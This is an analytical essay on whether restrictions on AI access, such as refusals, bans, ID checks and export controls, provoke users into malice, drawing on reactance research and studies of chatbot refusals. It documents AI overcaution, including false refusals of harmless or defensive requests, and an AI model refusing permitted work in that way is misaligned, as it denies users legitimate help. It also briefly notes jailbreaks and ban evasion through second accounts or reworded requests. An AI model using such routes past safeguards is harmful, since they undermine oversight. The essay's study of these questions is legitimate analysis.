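# Can restrictions on AI access create malicious users?

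## What would it mean for a restriction on AI to create a malicious user?

Restrictions on AI access are rules and technical measures that stop people from using an AI system or some of its abilities. AI companies and governments impose them mainly to prevent misuse, for example in hacking or dangerous biological work, but the restrictions also hinder people who mean no harm. A restriction would create a malicious user if it made one of these people so angry that they used or tried to use AI to harm others on purpose. It would then add to the misuse it was meant to prevent. This effect is usually called backlash. No known study measures it directly for AI, so any answer has to draw on related research and on reports of what restricted users have done.

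A typical case might begin with a developer who asks Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, for a rule that detects malware on the developer's own servers. The request is defensive, but it is full of patterns that an attacker's request would also contain, and the developer gets a notice that the content can't be shown. According to OpenAI's help pages, when a user of its GPT-5.6 models sends a high volume of requests that look risky to its automated systems, extra checks can run on everything the account sends to certain models, including questions unrelated to security. New risky-looking requests prolong the checks, and the thumbs-down button does not end them. Security professionals can apply for Trusted Access, a programme for vetted users that requires an identity check, but passing that check may not be enough. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a thread on OpenAI's developer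 forum, one user reports that the verification company Persona accepted their documents but OpenAI's system still treated them as unverified or ineligible.

So far the developer has lost some time and perhaps some goodwill towards OpenAI. What else would have to happen before this person harmed someone?

### The main restrictions

A refusal stops a single request, and a false refusal stops a harmless one. In *Silenced by Design*, Kariema El Touny (2026) describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a magazine article and a think-tank report on the use of AI in the war in Gaza. Copilot declined, citing "blocked content", although both texts were public and ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok summarised them.

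An account ban shuts a person out of the whole service, including anything they have stored or paid for there. Temporary suspensions do the same, and can affect people who did nothing to cause them. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an entire organisation can lose access to a model because of suspicious traffic if it is a business customer that has not given each end user a separate identifier.

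Identity checks make access depend on proof of who the user is. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks for a physical, government-issued photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie, and rules out scans and digital IDs. Sellers of computing power may run their own checks, known in finance as know-your-customer (KYC) rules, so that nobody can rent large numbers of chips anonymously. Under special access for vetted users, people who pass an identity check and can show a legitimate need get abilities that other users do not. OpenAI has built several tiers of such access for security work, and approval for one does not carry over to the next.

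Regional blocks exclude people by location. Anthropic lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban. Users may not know which rule they were banned under. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports complaints from Russian passport holders, one of them a paying subscriber in New Zealand, who lost their accounts after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the cause.

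The least selective restriction is to withdraw a model from everyone. Emily Forlini (2026) writes in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the Trump administration used export controls in June 2026 to block the distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had received reports of a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards, which affected Fable's limits on cyber tasks.

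### From a restriction to an act of harm

For any of these measures to turn a harmless person into one who does harm, seven things have to happen:

1. The person notices the restriction.
2. The person sees it as a loss.
3. The person judges the loss unjust.
4. The person blames someone for it.
5. The person forms an intent to harm.
6. The person finds a usable tool.
7. The person acts.

None of these steps follows automatically from the one before. Many users never ask for anything a filter would stop, so they do not notice the restriction. Others notice but do not care, because they had no use for the ability. Psychologists would expect a sense of loss to produce reactance, the motivation to regain a freedom that a person feels is threatened or gone. But people put up with losses they consider fair, and they may see an unfair loss as an accident. A person has a grievance, as meant here,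 only if they hold a lasting belief that someone has wronged them and can be blamed for it.

The step from grievance to intent differs from the earlier ones because the person has to start wanting somebody to suffer. Until then, they have had only thoughts and feelings that any dissatisfied customer might have. The target could be the company or someone else, and the person could cause harm with the ability that the company withheld or by some other means.

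Finding a tool is probably the easiest part. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* cites a count by the security vendor ThreatDown of more than 6,000 models on the hosting site Hugging Face that their makers label "guardrail-free", with 22 million downloads in 30 days. These figures don't show how many people use the models or whether the models can do anything dangerous, but they do show that a person who wants an AI system that won't refuse can get one.

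Since every step has to occur, the probabilities multiply. If half of the people at each stage went on to the next, one restricted person in 128 would reach the end. The one-half figure is only illustrative, and it is surely far too high for the step to an intent to harm. But restrictions affect a great many people, so even a tiny fraction may matter, which is why a break-even calculation is needed later on.

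Some real users have gone through part of this process. The best-documented is a security researcher with the online name log4j, who used Codex to reverse-engineer the software of a Samsung television. Jason Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, reports that OpenAI banned the account for "cyber abuse". According to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (2026), in *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听*, the ban came on 23 October, two days after the researcher published the work, and also took away about $500 of credit. The researcher had a loss, a sense of injustice and a company to blame, and responded by arguing publicly on social media that the work was local analysis of a device they owned and that they had never used OpenAI's tools to build an exploit. An OpenAI engineer, Tarun Gogineni, wrote that such blocks were "mostly accidental", and after 11 days the company restored the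 account and apologised.

Other users who got no apology also did not turn hostile, as far as their posts show. On the developer forum, xiehysh, in *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, describes losing a paid account in June 2026 after testing the security of the team's own app. OpenAI rejected the appeal, and xiehysh asked for a human review. Another developer, sergeykomlev, in *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, received a warning about a day after building an ordinary tool for exporting account records, then lost an appeal without learning which request had triggered the warning. This developer wanted better explanations and added, "I think strong protections are necessary."

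These posts are weak evidence, because people who want their accounts back have an incentive to sound reasonable, and someone planning revenge would be unlikely to announce it on the company's own forum. But the posts do show that a person can lose access, find the loss unfair and blame the company without seeking revenge.

Research has a similar limitation on a larger scale, because a study usually measures one or two of the seven steps and seldom follows the same people through all of them. Experiments on lost freedoms measure anger and desire for the forbidden thing. Studies of internet censorship count people who start using tools to evade it. Studies of political violence often begin with people who already hold a grievance or have already attacked someone. The rates from these studies cannot simply be multiplied, because they describe different populations, such as annoyed students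 in a laboratory and extremists in a database.

### Provoked, hardened and displaced users

Much of the talk about restrictions that backfire runs together three outcomes that differ in what happens to the person's intent.

| | Intent before the restriction | Intent after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provoked user | No intent to harm | Intends harm because of the restriction |
| Hardened user | Some hostile intent | More determined because of the restriction |
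| Displaced user | Any, harmless or hostile | Unchanged, but the person now uses a less restricted tool |

Only the provoked user became malicious because of the restriction. To use an invented example in place of a real one, suppose the developer from the opening case decides to take revenge on OpenAI after a third rejected appeal, and uses a downloaded model to break into the accounts of its support staff. If the malware rule had gone through, the developer would not have attacked anyone. This is hard to establish in a real case, because a person who attacks a company may well blame a ban for hostility that began before it.

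A hardened user might be a small-time fraudster who writes scam letters with a chatbot, loses the account, and takes the ban as a challenge to run a much bigger operation. The fraud existed before the ban, which made it worse. A ban also preceded the Tumbler Ridge shooting, in which a resident of that British Columbia town killed eight people and then herself on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had banned an account linked to her in June 2025 after its systems flagged misuse "in furtherance of violent activities", as CJDC-TV reported in *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). She got round the ban with a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had named her, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). The signs of violent intent came before the ban, so the ban did not provoke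 it. The ban would have hardened her if it strengthened her resolve, but neither report contains evidence that it did. The reports do document a different serious failure, since the ban did not keep a dangerous person off ChatGPT.

A restriction can displace users to another model without changing their intentions, as happened at Hugging Face in July 2026. An autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company's security team tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards blocked the work, because the team had to submit real attack commands and the filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, and used it to work through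 more than 17,000 recorded events.

Displaced users do not always move to an unsupervised tool. In the forum thread about failed identity checks, another user cancelled a ChatGPT subscription and moved to Claude, a competitor's hosted model that was less restricted for them because Anthropic's own verification programme had approved them.

This is why evasion alone cannot show that a restriction provoked or hardened anybody. We would expect a defender in a hurry, a hobbyist with a television, and a killer all to open a second account or download a model. To tell them apart, we need to know what each person wanted before and after the restriction, and a count of downloads or duplicate accounts doesn't include that information.

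### Two opposing positions

One view is that heavy control alienates harmless people and drives them to unsupervised tools. Koebler argues that lockouts over reverse engineering suggest that the future lies in open-weight, local and uncensored models. The technology blogger Andrew Curran, whom 凤凰网 quotes on the Samsung case, called a ban on such work pointless and counterproductive because people will cancel their subscriptions and do the same thing with a less restricted model. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that defenders in the middle of an attack cannot rely on tools that refuse to examine malicious code, and that open models let them work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, concluded more broadly that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle.

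Delangue's business depends on open models, though that does not make his argument wrong. The company's own disclosure is more careful than either Delangue or Sacks and states that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". All four describe displacement, resentment and a loss to defenders, but none argues that restrictions make people malicious. That conclusion would also require evidence that grievance leads to malicious intent, which their examples do not provide.

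The opposing view is that denying someone a dangerous ability works regardless of how they feel about it. Causing harm requires both intent and ability, so a furious person who cannot build a weapon is less dangerous than a contented one who can. OpenAI's policy on hacking comes close to this view. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) observes that a request to find vulnerabilities in code might come from someone who wants to repair it or from someone who wants to break in. OpenAI therefore trains models to refuse clearly malicious requests, monitors for suspicious activity, and reserves the riskier abilities for people it has vetted. It admits that such restrictions have "historically created friction for good-faith work", and aims to reduce that friction while keeping the controls. The export controls of June 2026 followed the same logic with less effort to reduce the friction,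 since they took two models away from law-abiding customers to keep one set of abilities from attackers.

The two positions conflict less than their advocates suggest. One is mostly about what happens to the many harmless users and the other about what the few hostile ones can do, so both could be right. They conflict over whether the ability is available elsewhere. If a hostile person can get equivalent help from a model on their own computer, the block burdens harmless users and delays the attacker by only an hour or so. If no such model exists, the attacker is stuck, however angry. OpenAI itself expected in February 2026 that there would "soon be many cyber-capable models with broad availability", including open-weight ones. The case for denial is therefore strongest for abilities that only a few companies' models have, and it weakens as free models catch up.

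## When does losing a freedom make people want it more?

Reactance is the urge to regain a lost or threatened freedom. The American psychologist Jack Brehm set out a theory of it in 1966. It may explain why a blocked developer would feel something stronger than inconvenience, so it is relevant to the early steps between a restriction and an act of harm. Psychologists have tested the theory for sixty years, often with health messages, and have learned a good deal about when people get annoyed but much less about what they do next.

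### How reactance arises

The theory starts with a freedom that a person believes they have. *Don't Tread on Me*, a review of the research by Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), says the person has to know about the freedom and feel able to use it. Someone who has never thought of asking a chatbot to take apart a television's software has no such freedom to lose. The researcher log4j, whom OpenAI banned over the Samsung television, had been using Codex for that. If Brehm was right, a company that takes away an ability its customers already use should expect more reactance than one that never released it.

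Next, something threatens or eliminates the freedom. An outright ban eliminates it, while a warning or social pressure only threatens it. Even a favour can cause reactance if people feel pressure to return it. In experiments, people who only learned that others had lost a freedom also showed reactance, though their physical response was slower than that of people who had lost it themselves. A banned AI user who describes the ban on social media could therefore cause reactance in many readers who still have their accounts.

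*We're all in this together*, a study of reactions to COVID-19 rules, explains that the amount of reactance depends on how important the freedom is to the person and how far the threat goes. A freedom should matter more when nothing else meets the same need, as when a hungry person loses the only food available. Brehm also expected more reactance when a person loses a larger share of their freedoms, or when one loss implies that others will follow. A developer who cannot get one malware rule has lost little, but the threatened freedom is much bigger if the refusal means that OpenAI now distrusts the account and may block all its security work.

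Some of these refinements have little support. Rosenberg and colleagues cite one early experiment supporting the prediction about the share of freedoms and one against it. They also note that researchers have done little to test whether it matters that a freedom is irreplaceable.

### What people do about it

The most direct response to losing a freedom is to do the forbidden thing, a form of backlash that psychologists call a boomerang effect. Underage American college students drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21, according to a 1989 study that Rosenberg and colleagues cite. Other changes in those years could have contributed, but a 1991 experiment found a similar effect, with forceful messages against alcohol increasing students' drinking more than mild ones did. People may also do something that resembles the forbidden thing. *Analysis and Psychoeducational Implications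 of the Behavior Factor During the COVID-19 Emergency* gives the example of smoking more when drugs are off limits. People may also watch or encourage others who still do what they cannot.

The forbidden thing may also become more attractive. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) describes one of Brehm's experiments, in which people rated a record as much more desirable after they learned that they could not choose it as a gift. People may also turn against whoever imposed the restriction. Often they just think or speak badly of the source, but *Turning Restriction Into Change* (Uhl-Haedicke, Klackl and colleagues, 2019) mentions aggression meant to force the source to remove the threat to their freedom. An angry appeal to OpenAI or a social media campaign would serve that purpose, and so in principle would an attack on the company.

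Most blocked AI users can still get what they wanted by rewording the request, opening a second account or trying another model, and then they have no lost freedom left to regain. Reactance theory therefore gives much more reason to expect blocks to displace users than to provoke them. *Rebels for a reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) recommends substitutes as a remedy. It describes an experiment in which thrill-seekers became less willing to support political violence when researchers offered them a peaceful but exciting way to further the same political aims. An unrestricted open-weight model is also a substitute, and would probably calm a blocked hobbyist. But blocks work best against attackers when no substitute exists, and those blocks should provoke the most reactance.

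### How psychologists measure reactance

Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly, so early researchers inferred it from its effects, such as a higher rating for the record. The usual method today comes from Dillard and Shen, who compared four models in 2005 and concluded that reactance is a mixture of anger and negative thoughts. Researchers typically measure the anger with a four-item questionnaire. To measure the thoughts, they have either coders or the participants themselves rate what the participants were thinking.

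In the full sequence, a person first perceives a threat to their freedom and then reacts with anger and negative thoughts. Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025), in *Pushing Reactance Theory*, tested this order against its logical alternatives in a web experiment with 955 people and found that it fit the data better. But anger and negative thoughts are at best signs of a motivation, and Schumpe and Leander point out that the motivational part of the theory is still largely an assumption. A user who got angry at a refusal but made no further attempt to get what was refused would still score high on these measures.

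The Salzburg State Reactance Scale comes closer to measuring behaviour, because some of its ten items cover aggressive intentions, though these can be mild. Uhl-Haedicke and colleagues told students about a plan for environmental work at their university, compulsory for some and voluntary for others, and gave them items from the scale. On one item, students rated how strongly they wanted to complain to the curricular committee. The intention items averaged 1.88 across all the students, on a scale from 1 to 5.

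*Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* (Sittenthaler et al., 2015) found that people felt similar amounts of reactance to both kinds of restriction, but their heart rates rose immediately when the restriction was illegitimate and after a delay when it was legitimate. The participants only imagined the situations, so the result may not hold for a real ban. If it does, a company cannot avoid annoying people just by having a good reason for a restriction, although a good reason may still affect what they do once they are annoyed.

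Some people also seem to react more strongly than others to losing a freedom. In one COVID-19 study that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, a message that vaccination was mandatory produced more reactance than a message that it was voluntary, but only among people who scored high on reactance as a personality trait. Psychologists dispute whether the questionnaires used to score people measure a stable trait. The possibility still matters here because the average reaction to a restriction is a poor guide to how the few angriest people will react.

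### How strong the effect is

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (Li and Shi, 2025), a meta-analysis, pooled 146 effect sizes from 33 studies. It compared messages that used freedom-threatening language, such as "you must", with gentler versions. The forceful wording correlated with overall reactance (r = .20), anger (r = .21) and negative thoughts (r = .17).

A correlation of 0 would mean that the wording made no difference, and a correlation of 1 that it determined reactance completely. Squaring .20 gives .04, so the wording accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in reactance. If equal numbers of people read each version and their reactance scores follow a bell curve, about 58 of every 100 readers of the forceful version would score above the overall midpoint, compared with 42 of every 100 readers of the gentle one.

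*Ditch the directives*, Hong Kong Baptist University's summary of the same research, adds that people reacted more strongly to text alone than to richer formats such as video, and more strongly to messages about things they did habitually. Both conditions apply to a heavy user of a coding assistant who gets a written refusal.

*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. The studies' results generally agreed with reactance theory but varied widely, partly with participants' age and gender. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) found that reactance was consistently but relatively weakly linked to lower persuasion, and that messages with more threatening features did not provoke a more intense reaction.

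Li and Shi put numbers on that link. Persuasion had a correlation of –.23 with anger and –.18 with negative thoughts, so angrier readers were somewhat less persuaded. Multiplying the two links gives a rough estimate of how much forceful wording reduces persuasion by way of reactance:

- through anger, .21 × –.23 ≈ –.05
- through negative thoughts, .17 × –.18 ≈ –.03

Anger and negative thoughts overlap, so adding these figures would count part of the effect twice. Even the sum is about –.08. With an indirect effect of –.05, about 48 of every 100 people who read the forceful version would be above the midpoint for persuasion, compared with 52 of every 100 who read the gentle one.

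This calculation assumes that reactance causes the loss of persuasion. Some people probably get angry at a message because they already disagree with it, so the true effect would be smaller. The calculation also assumes that both links are linear and hold for the same people, although the averages come from different sets of studies. If the people who get angriest at forceful wording are also those whose anger changes their behaviour most, multiplying the two averages gives too low a figure. The rare person who might become a provoked user could well react strongly in both ways, and average correlations can't rule that out.

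A banned user has also lost more than someone who reads a bossy leaflet. *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* reports an experiment with about 100 participants in which people under a restriction scored 0.92 or 1.26 standard deviations higher on reactance than people without one, depending on how the message framed the goal. Li and Shi's correlation of .20 corresponds to a difference of only about 0.4 standard deviations. Small experiments tend to exaggerate effects, but a restriction plausibly provokes more reactance than a bossy tone does.

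In *Threat to Freedom*, restricted participants also showed more reactance when the message was framed as something to avoid than as something to achieve. *Taming the white bear* describes a similar contrast in a pilot study of 181 students with candy in front of them. Those told not to eat it felt clearly more restricted than a control group (by 0.45 standard deviations), while those told to eat it did not. An AI refusal is a prohibition, so it is the more irritating kind of restriction.

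Even so, the typical feeling is mild. *Don't touch that dial* measured about 500 people's responses to changes that someone else made to their smart thermostat settings. Average anger was 1.77 without a justification and 1.49 with one, both low scores. Reactance also does not always lead to backlash. *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) found that messages about the scientific consensus on climate change may provoke reactance in conservatives, but its meta-analysis found no evidence that the messages backfire.

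### From anger to harm

Most of these experiments test the wording of a message and measure attitudes within minutes. *Reducing Psychological Reactance to Health Promotion Messages* is an exception and surveyed 394 people about exercise or nutrition appeals immediately and again a week later. A week is still short compared with the months over which a grievance might develop.

None of the studies measures an intent to harm anyone. The nearest evidence is about reactance that spreads to other behaviour. In surveys and experiments in Germany and the United States, Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021, *Vaccination policy reactance*) found that reactance to compulsory COVID-19 vaccination could reduce people's intention to get a flu vaccine and to follow other protective rules. Skipping these precautions could endanger people who had nothing to do with the mandate, but a person who skips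 a flu vaccine out of irritation does not usually want anybody to fall ill.

### Certain and uncertain restrictions

People sometimes resent losing a freedom and sometimes talk themselves into accepting the loss, which psychologists call rationalization. Laurin and colleagues suspected that which reaction people have depends on whether the restriction is certain, and ran two experiments to test this.

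In the first study, 76 students read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing more. Another group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the change would definitely happen. The rest read that it would happen if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Everyone then rated how much they would support the lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

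Students who thought the change was certain viewed it more favourably than the control group did (a standardised effect of 0.26, p = .04), while those who thought it was only likely viewed it less favourably (–0.18, p = .06). The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real effect, and .06 just misses the usual threshold of .05. The effects were larger among frequent drivers, at 0.41 and –0.40. Infrequent drivers showed neither reactance nor rationalization, presumably because they had little to lose.

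The second experiment, with 258 American adults, was about a ban on using a phone while driving. Some participants read that the ban was certain, others that there was a small or a reasonable chance that officials would vote it down, and a control group read about no ban. The text was about the United States for half of the participants and India for the other half. Participants who read that a ban in the United States was certain said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them. Those who read that it might be voted down said that it mattered more, and the size of the chance made no difference. A ban in India had no such effects. This counts against the explanation that readers took certainty as a sign of a good policy, because they could have drawn the same conclusion about India.

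The groups behind this result were small, with about 25 people each in the first experiment and 32 in the second, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication. The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals for *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, and the effects were on average half as large as in the originals. An effect half the size would have been very hard to detect with 25 people per group.

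Related studies give mixed support. Uhl-Haedicke and colleagues told each of 109 students that environmental work at their university was either voluntary, permanently compulsory, or compulsory for a six-month trial. Neither compulsory version raised reactance significantly, so the study did not reproduce the contrast, though it was also small. They also cite research on Swiss smoking bans, which found that acceptance grew over time in areas with strict rules and was lower in areas with laxer ones. People in the strict areas may have been more favorable to such bans from the start.

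*Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm, 2025) draws on surveys of 49,674 people and six experiments with 4,629 more. According to Becker (2025), writing for the Technical University of Munich, half of the experimental participants considered a measure about to start, such as a speed limit or a tax on meat, and half considered one already in place for a year. Reactance was lower for the established measures, because people thought less about what they personally had lost. This result fits the idea that people come to terms with settled rules, but the study did not test whether a small chance of escaping a rule makes people angrier.

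The evidence for rationalization also has problems. Laurin and colleagues based the prediction in their speed-limit study partly on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have already done. *When replication fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses the largest multi-laboratory attempt to replicate one of that theory's standard experiments, which failed. The failure weakens part of the theoretical basis for the prediction but does not refute the speed-limit study.

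### AI rules that are enforced unevenly

Many AI restrictions are "nonabsolute", the term Laurin and colleagues used for a restriction that exempts some people, is hard to enforce or might be repealed. Copilot refused to summarise texts that three other chatbots accepted. OpenAI exempts vetted users from some of its limits, and it reversed log4j's ban but not xiehysh's. A user who knows this has good reason to think that a block could have been decided differently. The 2012 experiments would then predict reactance, especially among heavy users, who resemble the frequent drivers.

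This is an extrapolation, because the experiments varied only the chance that a law would pass, and nobody in them faced a rule that some people escaped. Enforcement can also be so weak that it hardly bothers anyone. Schumpe and Leander describe a later theory of Brehm's in which motivation is weakest when regaining a freedom is either very easy or impossible. A filter that people can bypass with a slight rewording should therefore annoy few of them, while one they can bypass only occasionally, after a lot of effort, should annoy them most. Experiments in which chatbots refuse requests can test these predictions more directly than experiments about speed limits can.

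Siegel and Rosenberg, whose work Rosenberg and colleagues summarise, propose a "reactive spiral" in which a person who is still angry about one threat to their freedom becomes more sensitive to the next. This could happen to a Codex user whose new requests keep prolonging the extra checks. The decline that Granulo and colleagues found might also be weaker for AI, because each refusal reminds users of their personal loss, but they can't see any attack the filter may have prevented.

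On this evidence, a company would do more harm than good by abolishing appeals and exemptions to make its rules feel absolute. Only small experiments about attitudes suggest a benefit, and people such as Hugging Face's security team would have no way to get a mistaken block lifted. The policy might also fail, because a user who can download another model knows that the restriction is not absolute.

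## How do people react when a chatbot refuses them?

A few recent studies have looked at chatbot refusals themselves, which gives more direct evidence about AI users than experiments on speed limits and health leaflets. The most detailed, *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person judged eight chatbot responses, for a total of 3,840 judgements.

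The questions were neutral, but each came with a role that gave the participant a harmless or malicious reason for asking. Someone who asked "How do vaccines work?" might be playing a medical student with an assignment or a person writing a speech to convince people that vaccines are dangerous. Some participants got full answers in their harmless roles and refusals in their malicious ones. The rest got false refusals in their harmless roles and full answers in their malicious ones.

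### Five ways to respond

Zheng and colleagues compared a full answer with four kinds of refusal. The examples below are invented responses to one of the study's questions, about common ways to prevent network intrusions. The last two columns give average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

| Response | What the chatbot does | Example | Frustration | Willingness to use it again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
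| Full compliance | Answers completely and specifically | "Use a firewall, two-step logins and prompt updates. Here is how to set up each one." | 2.30 | 5.49 |
| Partial compliance | Answers vaguely, without saying that it is holding anything back | "Most organisations combine technical tools with staff training." | 3.41 | 4.28 |
| Redirection | Declines and offers something related | "I can't go into that, but I can suggest some general reading on online safety." | 4.57 | 3.24 |
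| Refusal with an explanation | Declines and gives a reason | "I can't help, because this could assist someone who wants to avoid detection." | 4.61 | 3.30 |
| Flat refusal | Declines and gives no reason | "I can't answer that." | 5.15 | 2.51 |

Compared with a full answer, a flat refusal raised frustration by 2.85 points, while partial compliance raised it by 1.11, or 61 per cent less. Partial compliance also reduced people's willingness to return by 59 per cent less than a flat refusal did. Giving a reason for refusing eased frustration much less than partial compliance did, but it made the chatbot seem considerably more open about its decision.

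Most of the frustration was probably disappointment. The average of 5.15 out of 7 is high compared with the mild anger in most reactance experiments, but participants were rating whether they felt blocked, disappointed or annoyed at not getting what they had requested. That is close to a description of being refused. On a separate question about feeling hurt, bothered or distressed, a flat refusal scored only 3.46, compared with 1.88 for a full answer.

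Partial compliance may also do worse in practice than it did in the study. Participants saw only one response, whereas a developer who needs the details will ask again and may realise that the chatbot is being vague on purpose. Whether it is fair to conceal limits from users is a separate question. Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models rarely used partial compliance, and that reward models, which score responses during training, often ranked it last.

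### Harmless and malicious roles

Zheng and colleagues report that people in a malicious role reacted worse to refusals than people in a harmless one. They base this on a regression in which a malicious role added an estimated 0.54 points to the frustration caused by a flat refusal. If the same were true of real users, refusals would annoy malicious users more than harmless ones.

That estimate can't be read on its own. The regression also included a term for whether the response suited the role, and in this experiment that follows entirely from the role and from whether the chatbot refused. Many different sets of estimates would therefore fit the data equally well. Only their sums can be interpreted. Compared with a person in a harmless role who got a full answer, a flat refusal changed frustration as follows:

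- harmless role: 2.58 for the refusal + 0.69 for an unsuitable response = 3.27
- malicious role: 2.58 for the refusal – 0.34 for the role + 0.54 for the combination = 2.78

People were more frustrated by flat refusals, explanations and redirections when their role was harmless than when it was malicious. Partial compliance frustrated people almost equally in both roles. The published claim does fit some other ratings. For example, people in a malicious role found partial compliance less helpful.

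Neither result is strong evidence about real attackers. The participants were online workers who had no plan to deceive or hack anybody and lost nothing when the chatbot refused. Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that the participants stayed in their roles. The role explained almost none of the variation in ratings, perhaps because motives hardly affect how a refusal feels, or because nobody in the study really had the motive. A real fraudster might expect refusals and not be bothered by them.

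### Real users with their own questions

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors make their own requests instead of role-playing. They see responses from two models and choose the better one or declare a tie. Pasch trained a classifier to separate ethical refusals, where the model objects to the request, from technical refusals, where it lacks some ability or information, such as today's gold price. The classifier, which also identified disclaimers and ordinary answers, was right 88 per cent of the time on test data.

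Ordinary answers won 36 per cent of their comparisons, technical refusals 16 per cent and ethical refusals 8 per cent. When the other model gave an ordinary answer, technical refusals won 13 per cent of the time and ethical refusals 4 per cent. After adjusting for the models involved and features such as length, Pasch estimated that a technical refusal reduced the chance of winning by 21 percentage points and an ethical refusal by 37.

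People predictably prefer an answer to no answer, but the gap between the two kinds of refusal needs explaining, because neither gives the user what they wanted. Pasch suggests that ethical refusals seem patronising because they appear to judge the user. A simpler explanation is that someone who asks for the gold price may prefer a model that admits it doesn't know to one that makes up a number. The data can't show which explanation is right, because the votes don't record people's reasons.

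Users were a little more forgiving when a refusal had an obvious justification. Ethical refusals won 11 per cent of the time when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the request as potentially harmful, and 7 per cent when it did not. But 70 per cent of ethical refusals responded to requests the tool had not flagged, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Longer ethical refusals also did better, perhaps because they gave reasons or alternatives.

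### How a refusal can accuse someone

The reason a chatbot gives for refusing a request implies who is at fault. Saying it lacks an ability puts the blame on the chatbot, citing its rules puts the blame on whoever wrote them, and calling the request harmful or illegal puts the blame on the user.

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this distinction to sort the refusals that 16 models gave to 200 harmful requests. About 70 per cent gave an ethical reason, 23 per cent gave no reason, 6 per cent cited rules and 1 per cent cited a lack of ability. Apologies appeared in more than 90 per cent of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024, but in at most 4 per cent by early 2026. More than half of all refusals offered help with something else.

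Suppose the developer who wanted a malware-detection rule gets this refusal: "I can't help with this, because creating malware is illegal and puts people at risk." The developer never asked for malware, so the refusal amounts to a false accusation. A reworded refusal could still withhold the rule without accusing the developer of a crime: "I can't write this rule, because my guidelines block code that contains attack patterns, even for defence. I can help you test a rule you already have."

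The rewording makes the refusal less insulting, but it also makes it clearer to the developer that the company is to blame, which matters for how a grievance might lead to harm. It is unknown which effect matters more, because Li and colleagues analysed only the models' text and did not ask users how they felt about it. The requests in their study were also harmful, so moral language was often appropriate. Models may use less of it when they wrongly refuse a harmless request.

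An experiment on advice gives some idea of how much tone matters. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) asked 158 people to imagine that they were about to do something unwise, such as eating fast food despite high blood pressure. A chatbot then either told them directly what they should not do or politely suggested an alternative. On a scale from 1 to 7, average anger was 2.45 after direct advice and 1.73 after polite advice. Participants also felt that the chatbot threatened their freedom more when it was direct (2.75 on average) than when it was polite (2.00). Both differences are fairly large, although all the scores are low.

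In a third version, the chatbot let its disapproval slip, corrected itself and then made a gentler suggestion. This made participants almost as angry as the direct advice did (2.39), so polite words may not help much if the judgement behind them is still obvious. But participants could ignore the advice and still have the burger in the imagined scenario, whereas a refused user doesn't get what they asked for, however polite the refusal is.

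### How often models refuse harmless requests

The number of people who could become provoked users depends partly on how many receive a false refusal. In Pasch's data, which cover older models, 1,859 of about 100,000 responses (just under 2 per cent) were ethical refusals of requests that a moderation tool had not flagged. This is a rough estimate of false refusals, because the tool may have missed some objectionable requests.

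Newer models seem to rarely refuse harmless general requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) collected responses from six models in August 2026 to 7,664 prompts, including 5,914 from test sets of requests that look unsafe but are not. The models answered nearly everything in the older of these test sets. Jordan also repeated the prompts that each model had refused, leaving out the clearly harmful ones. Depending on the model, between 9 and 144 prompts got a mixture of refusals and answers. Those numbers are small, but such inconsistency might make a restriction feel negotiable and so cause more reactance.

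Specialists can have a very different experience. In May 2026, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design tasks. The tasks came in sets of three that were alike except for the protein involved, which was harmless, borderline or potentially dangerous. One harmless task was to design a molecule that binds to EGFR, an ordinary human protein. Across all three risk levels, the models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for models reached through Anthropic's service as for the others, though the estimate is imprecise.

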